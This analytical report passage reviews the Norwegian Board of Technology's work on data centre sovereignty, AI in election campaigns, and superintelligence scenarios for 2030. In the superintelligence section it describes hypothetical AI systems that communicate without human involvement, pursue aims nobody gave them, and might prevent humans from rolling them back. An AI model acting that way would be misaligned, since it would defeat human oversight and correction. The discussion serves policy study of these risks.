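The best-known figure from the report is that foreigners own about 90 per cent of Norwegian data centre capacity. Løndal and colleagues corrected an early version of their article that wrongly gave the figure as nine out of ten data centres. The figure includes owners of every foreign nationality, while Tennøe's hard case concerns only owners subject to American law.

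Haraldsen points to a distinction in the report that matters more for sovereignty. One company may own the building, another may supply what it needs to operate, and a third may sell the services that use its computing power. The third company decides what the machines do and creates most of the value. If a Norwegian-owned data centre ran an American company's chatbot, the ownership figure would improve, but Norwegian users would still depend on the American company as much as before.

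### A "scare report"?

The trade body Norsk Datasenterindustri attacked the report before it was published, objecting that the Board had shared a summary without the full figures, as Resvoll (2026) reported in *Datasenterindustrien slakter Teknologirådet*. The complaint was fair, since nobody could check the conclusions without those figures.

After the report came out, Øystein Eriksen Søreide, who heads the technology employers' association Abelia, called it a scare report. He found much of it useful, but objected to a passage saying that data centres could in theory use more than half of Norway's hydropower in 2036. He told Wilhelmsen and Andreassen (2026), in *Abelia og Norsk Datasenterindustri kritiserer Teknologirådet*, that the energy directorate NVE expected data centres' electricity use to rise from 3 terawatt-hours today to 8 in 2030, and that power-intensive industry already used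 more than 35.

Søreide compared a theoretical maximum with a forecast for a year six years earlier, but he had reason to doubt the maximum. If every connected and reserved megawatt ran at full power all year, data centres would use about 45 terawatt-hours, roughly a third of Norway's normal hydropower. Reaching half would also require many of the projects still in the queue. The Board had a good answer about the forecast, though. In 2024 NVE did not expect data centres to reach 4 terawatt-hours before 2030, but they used 3.3 in 2025.

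Frisch, who wanted the Board closed, concentrated on value creation. According to figures Statistics Norway had just published, value creation from data centres rose 41 per cent in 2024, to just below that of power-intensive industry. He thought this removed the whole basis for the Board's main conclusion. Tennøe replied that the figure varies over time, as the report had stated, and that other industry had been far ahead in recent years and was still ahead, though by a smaller margin.

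The two agree on the number but disagree about its importance. Frisch is right that the Board can no longer rely on a large gap in value per unit of electricity. But the Board's main message was that Norway lacks the means to choose between projects, and one better year for data centres does not change that. A study by SINTEF and NTNU, which Resvoll (2026) had described in *Rapport* in August 2026, supports the Board's view of local value. It found less local value creation in data centres than in power-intensive industry. However, both institutions had a member in the Board's expert group, so the study is only partly independent support.

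Nobody answered two of Frisch's other arguments, though both deserved a reply. He thought the comparison should include the subsidised power and very low electricity tax that traditional industry benefits from. He also argued that suppliers will have work long after construction ends, because data centres replace servers and processors every three to five years and need regular rebuilding. The second argument is weaker than it looks because the expensive parts come from abroad, though installing them would still require Norwegian electricians and cooling engineers.

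Frisch pointed out that foreign investors had put up 92 per cent of the money when Norsk Hydro started in 1905. Tennøe argued that the same history supported his side. After foreigners bought up Norwegian waterfalls, the Storting passed licensing laws and introduced the right of reversion, under which waterfalls and power plants go to the state when a licence runs out. Foreign money was welcome on terms that kept value in the country. Tennøe's argument is stronger, since the Board was also asking for terms.

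Frisch has an interest in the outcome, since he runs a PR agency and says he has worked closely with data centre companies for eight years. The Board's side has interests too, since its chair, Sverre Gotaas, sat in the expert group and runs Herøya Industripark, where the industry association wants stricter rules for data centres. These connections don't make either side's arguments wrong.

### No halt, but what instead?

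Haraldsen read the finished report as an attack on the government's data centre strategy from June 2025, which he considered outdated after little more than a year. He did not think the report supported a halt. The text he quotes supports his reading, since it warns that data centres may displace other activities without contributing to sovereignty, security or value creation, and calls for clearer priorities. The Board also told NRK that the report in no way argues against data centres in Norway.

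Still, the difference between conditions and a halt is smaller than Haraldsen suggests. Tennøe's examples of countries that make demands include Denmark, which has temporarily stopped all new grid connections while it changes its system. Finland has removed tax advantages, and Ireland requires new data centres to bring their own power generation. Tennøe expects more companies to try to build in Norway if its neighbours become stricter and it does not.

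The projects are hard to rank because the four kinds of benefit do not show which project should come first. One data centre may heat a whole town but serve foreign video streaming, while another wastes its heat but stores Norwegian health records. A system that simply added up points could let plenty of surplus heat make up for a complete lack of strategic value. In autumn 2025 the Board planned to deliver both analysis and policy recommendations before the summer of 2026. The analysis came in October, and at the end of that month Tennøe promised that the expert group would propose a ranking mechanism before the end of the year.

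## False content, elections and control of advanced AI

The last five recommendations in the 2024 report are protective measures covering labelling of AI-made content, rules for election campaigns, fact-checking, a national function against foreign influence, and AI security. Debates about AI and democracy tend to mix three risks, and a measure that helps with one may not help with another.

| Risk | How it does harm | Main answers |
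|---|---|---|
| Deception | People believe a forged recording, image or news story | Labelling, fact-checking, campaign rules |
| Flooding | Machine-made content drowns out human voices or makes people doubt what is true | Support for edited media, teaching people to check sources |
| Loss of democratic control | Developers, users or the systems themselves act beyond the reach of parliaments and courts | AI security, regulation, international cooperation |

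A foreign state can use both deception and flooding, so a national function would have to deal with both. The measures can also conflict. If the authorities warn loudly about deepfakes, fewer people may believe a forged recording, but more may doubt a real one, and a politician can dismiss an embarrassing real recording as fake.

### Free speech and machines that write

NIM, Norway's national human rights institution, has written a report with the Board every year since 2022. Their 2023 report, *Generativ kunstig intelligens og ytringsfrihet*, was about generative AI and freedom of expression. A government commission on free speech had finished shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and the two institutions presented their report as the chapter the commission had no time to write.

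The two institutions argued that generative models can take part in public debate much as people do, because they produce text, images and voices that pass as human work. The models are not neutral, because their output reflects opinions in their training data, the views of the people who rate their answers during training, and limits that companies alone set. Both institutions expected that anyone would be able to produce convincing content, that disinformation would become more advanced, and that content would be adapted to each reader.

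Their evidence was uneven. One good example was a law professor accused of sexual harassment based on a Washington Post article that a chatbot had made up, so a false story can harm someone even if nobody meant to spread one. They also cited an analysis of 162,000 social media profiles discussing the attack on Gaza, which found that one in four was fake. That figure came from Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts. Such accounts were common long before ChatGPT, so the figure is weak evidence of what generative AI added.

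Freedom of expression includes the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. Teknologirådet and NIM examined generative AI in light of the usual reasons for protecting that freedom: the search for truth, each person's freedom to form opinions, democracy, and tolerance and diversity. They asked whether machines have a "right" to speak, whether machine-made speech deserves the same protection as human speech, and whether a state can ban machine-made disinformation without violating free speech.

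Chatbot output deserves protection even if the chatbot has no rights of its own, because people use it to express themselves and others have a right to read the result. A ban on disinformation is hard to defend because someone would have to decide what is false, often in the middle of a campaign, and the ban could also catch satire. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Elections* (2025), by the government-appointed Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Elections, describes a Norwegian example from the 2023 local elections, when a fake website for a local list, Sørlandspartiet, showed AI-made pictures of candidates who did not exist. It was a parody, but a hurried voter might not have noticed.

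Most of the measures in the 2023 report avoid this problem because they would strengthen reliable information without restricting speech. They include tools for verifying content, training in source criticism, support for edited media and a "psychological defence" against influence campaigns. The report also raises mandatory watermarking and more responsibility for the companies. These measures could restrict speech, depending on what the law required companies to remove.

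### Four proposals and their weak points

The main problem with labelling is that only honest people will do it. An unlabelled fake might even look more credible once readers expect labels. Labels may also become less informative. The cover of the 2023 report was made with the image generator Midjourney, and a note inside suggests that separating machine-made from human-made work may become impossible and "perhaps also meaningless". If so, a "made with AI" label will soon apply to nearly everything. It would be more useful to let newspapers and public bodies mark their genuine material so that others can verify it, because these organisations have good reason to take part.

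Fact-checkers usually respond after a false story has spread. The government's Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Elections concluded from the 2024 elections that whether content is true seems to matter less than whether it fits what people already believe. Even a quick correction will hardly stop people who share a fake because they like its message. Corrections are still worth funding because they can help journalists, officials and undecided voters.

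A national function to counter foreign influence would have to monitor public debate, which may lead the state to judge its own citizens' opinions. This is a real risk because foreign campaigns often spread messages that some citizens sincerely agree with. The function would be easier to defend if it traced who runs fake accounts and how they cooperate, published its findings, and let others judge whether the messages are true.

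Political parties can agree to campaign rules, but anonymous supporters and foreign intelligence services will not, so the rules won't bind them. Even so, the proposal for these rules progressed faster than the others.

### From a recommendation to a party agreement

In May 2024, the Board's expert group recommended that politicians agree on rules for using AI in election campaigns. The Board also argued for such rules in the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv, under the headline "Partiene bør lage regler for KI-valgkampen" (The parties should make rules for the AI election campaign). The Board describes the article as its own and doesn't name a writer. According to the Board, the Liberal Party then took the initiative to develop the rules.

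The citizens' workshop in September added its own proposals, including on when politicians should avoid using AI. In November the parties agreed not to make, use or spread deepfakes.

This is probably the Board's best example of influence on generative AI policy. The proposal was specific, a party picked it up, and a result followed within six months. But the account is the Board's own, and the parties gave up little by making the promise, because forging a recording of an opponent would risk a scandal with or without an agreement. For the same reason, a 2025 campaign without deepfakes from the parties would not prove that the agreement had worked.

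The agreement is also narrower than the question the citizens discussed. It does not stop a party from using AI to write speeches, answer voters or tailor messages to small groups. These uses are harder to regulate because many are harmless, but voters are more likely to encounter them than a forged video.

The government appointed the Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Elections on 6 June 2024, a week after the Board's report came out. The group delivered nine recommendations on 5 February 2025, in time for that year's parliamentary election. One was to make political actors responsible and support them, which fits well with the parties' agreement. Most of the others were tasks for the authorities, such as building AI expertise in the election administration, keeping in contact with the platforms and quickly introducing the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The group also wanted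 to reduce the basis for speculation about errors in the election process. This matters for trust because a false rumour about vote counting does more damage when people don't know how officials count the votes.

### What the elections of 2024 showed

In its trends for 2024, the Board warned of campaigns with "millions of bots". A year later, the government's group concluded that AI had so far mainly reinforced existing threats, and warned against overstating its importance. The Board was right that AI made fakes cheap to produce, but a large supply of them does not necessarily change many votes.

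The group's most worrying case was Romania's presidential election, an example of how AI, social media and cyber operations can together give foreign and domestic actors new ways to influence voters covertly. A pledge between parties offers little protection against such influence. In the United States, AI-made content attracted much attention and could affect what the campaign was about. Fake audio recordings had already appeared in Slovakia's 2023 campaign. Norway's agreement would help in such cases only if a party had made or shared the material.

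The Board also led an international comparison as chair of EPTA in 2024. It proposed the theme for that year's joint report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, wrote the Norwegian contribution and analysed those of 18 other members. According to the Board, the report covers elections and public debate, the use of AI in parliaments and public services, and digital sovereignty and democratic control. In October, 100 people, including 41 parliamentarians, discussed these subjects at a conference in the Storting. The choice of subjects was sensible, because a country that keeps deepfakes out of its campaigns may still have no say over the companies whose AI systems its voters use for information.

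### From AGI to superintelligence

Labels and campaign rules are based on the assumption that a person decides what an AI system produces, which becomes less certain as systems learn to plan and act for themselves. The Board's project on artificial general intelligence (AGI) started in May 2025 and was due to end in October 2026, according to its *Scenarios for Artificial General Intelligence*. The project was to find a useful working definition of AGI and develop scenarios for areas such as research, health care, public administration and national security. The Board planned a short report and a series of workshops. It reasoned that Norway should prepare whether AGI arrives within a few years, as some experts expect, or needs major scientific breakthroughs, as others think.

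In December 2025 the Board and NIM published a report on AI that surpasses humans, titled *Superintelligence, Power and Human Rights* in English. Hanne Sofie Lindahl and Joakim Valevatn led the work for the Board, together with Cecilie Hellestveit, Vidar Strømme and Vetle Seierstad from NIM.

Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) place AGI at the human level and superintelligence above it. They borrow three varieties of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: one that does what a human can do but much faster, one that combines many intelligent systems, and one that is simply smarter. They expect a superintelligence to act on its own, work across all fields and improve itself. They leave aside whether it would be conscious, since superintelligence does not require consciousness.

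They do not estimate how likely superintelligence is. They quote researchers who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and others, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect practical obstacles to slow development. They argue that control matters because losing control of increasingly autonomous systems could be serious, even if superintelligence is not guaranteed. This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it does not establish how much a government should spend or what it should give up.

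They also wrongly attribute to the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, a sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That sentence comes from a separate statement two months later. The difference matters because people can agree that the danger is great without wanting a pause. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the statement but not the letter.

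### Four versions of 2030

The main part of the report consists of four stories set in 2030. All of them assume that superintelligence has arrived and that the United States and China are racing each other. The stories differ in who controls the superintelligence.

**Companies.** In this scenario, Norway buys superintelligent services from foreign firms. Health queues shrink and case handling speeds up, but when something goes wrong the companies reply that they supply the technology "as is". Human rights treaties bind states, so Norway would still owe people their rights, but it could not inspect or correct the system behind the decisions. The company could correct the system but would owe people only what the contract said, and Norwegian courts would have little power over the company. The best services would go to people who could pay or whose data were valuable.

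In the scenario where states control advanced AI, Norway uses part of its oil fund to set up a national AI company. This makes it clear who is responsible, and the state can provide better welfare and health care. But it can also monitor everyone and intervene before a crime has happened. Rivalry between countries gives the government security reasons to extend its powers, and the Storting and the courts struggle to keep up. Citizens start to avoid opinions that might look suspicious.

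**Global cooperation.** American and Chinese intelligence services discover that their systems have started communicating without human involvement. After this scare, the great powers create a World AI Control Panel, slow development and partly roll back the most advanced models. They also agree on red lines: without human involvement, a system may not contact another state's systems, change its own code or take control of military capabilities. Human rights are better protected in this scenario than in the others, but unevenly, because authoritarian states demand weaker political rights and other states do little for social ones.

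In a scenario with many actors and nobody in overall control, open and leaked models have spread to universities, companies, criminals and individuals. One model produces an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and people use the same model to make resistant bacteria. Rights still exist in law, but no one can enforce them, and the rich buy private protection.

Teknologirådet and NIM conclude from the company story that state control is essential, and from the state story that such control can make the government too powerful. Both can be true. A state has legal duties that a company lacks, but those duties offer little protection if no court or parliament can check how the state uses the system. Giving them that ability is the hard part, and the state story gives little reason for hope, because people in it find the system ever harder to overrule despite a new supervisory body and an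 ethics council.

The division by owner also groups two different problems under "nobody in control". It can mean that many people control their own systems and some of them do harm, or that the systems pursue aims nobody gave them. Limits on who can download powerful models would help against misuse, but not against a system that its own developer cannot control, and a company or a government could have that problem too. Both great powers have it in the story about global cooperation, which turns out well because they notice in time and manage to roll the systems back, though a superintelligence might prevent them from doing so.

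The report ends with six conclusions, none of which is a detailed proposal. It calls for control by someone with legal responsibility, warns against dependence on companies and against a state that is too powerful, and stresses international cooperation. In the last conclusion, it calls for systems that people can check, dispersed power, openness and effective enforcement of the law. These principles are sound, but members of the Storting would have to work out what to vote for. The red lines in the global story are more concrete than any of the conclusions and would have made a good proposal.

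### Tennøe's position and the Lysne panel

In the foreword, Tennøe and NIM's director, Kai Spurkland, call responsible development and use of powerful AI "a pressing democratic challenge" that requires insight into the technology, political will and strong protection of rights. Along with his remark in 2024 that AI may have goals unlike ours, this shows that Tennøe takes loss of control seriously. But he doesn't say in either statement how likely it is, or whether anyone should stop building more powerful systems. The report mentions an appeal from October 2025, signed by more than 70,000 people, to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. The report neither supports nor rejects the appeal.

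In the autumn of 2026, staff at the American AI company Anthropic gave dramatic warnings about AI, and its head, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation and a slower pace. Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre discussed the situation with colleagues abroad, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, suspected the American companies of wanting regulation that would slow their competitors and protect their own lead. Urke reported in October that researchers in Norway had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats.

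On 13 November the digitalisation ministry announced an expert group to quickly assess what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). The group has eight members and is led by Olav Lysne, a researcher at SimulaMet and professor at OsloMet (Teige, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*, 2026). Its advice is due by 1 March 2027 and will inform a new national AI strategy and a revised national security strategy.

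The panel works in the same field as recommendation 12 in the 2024 report, AI security, but did not necessarily result from it. The panel came two and a half years later, and the warnings of autumn 2026 would be reason enough for a government to act. Its task is also more immediate than the Board's scenarios for 2030, since a terrorist could misuse AI to make a weapon long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen*, reported from the panel's first meeting that its subjects range from biological weapons to technology that gets completely out of control.

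Jørgenrud also asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, whether Norway could have its own AI rules that go further than the AI Act. Such rules could govern how Norwegian hospitals, agencies and companies use advanced models, but they would have much less effect on how American and Chinese companies develop those models, and a loss of control would most likely begin there.
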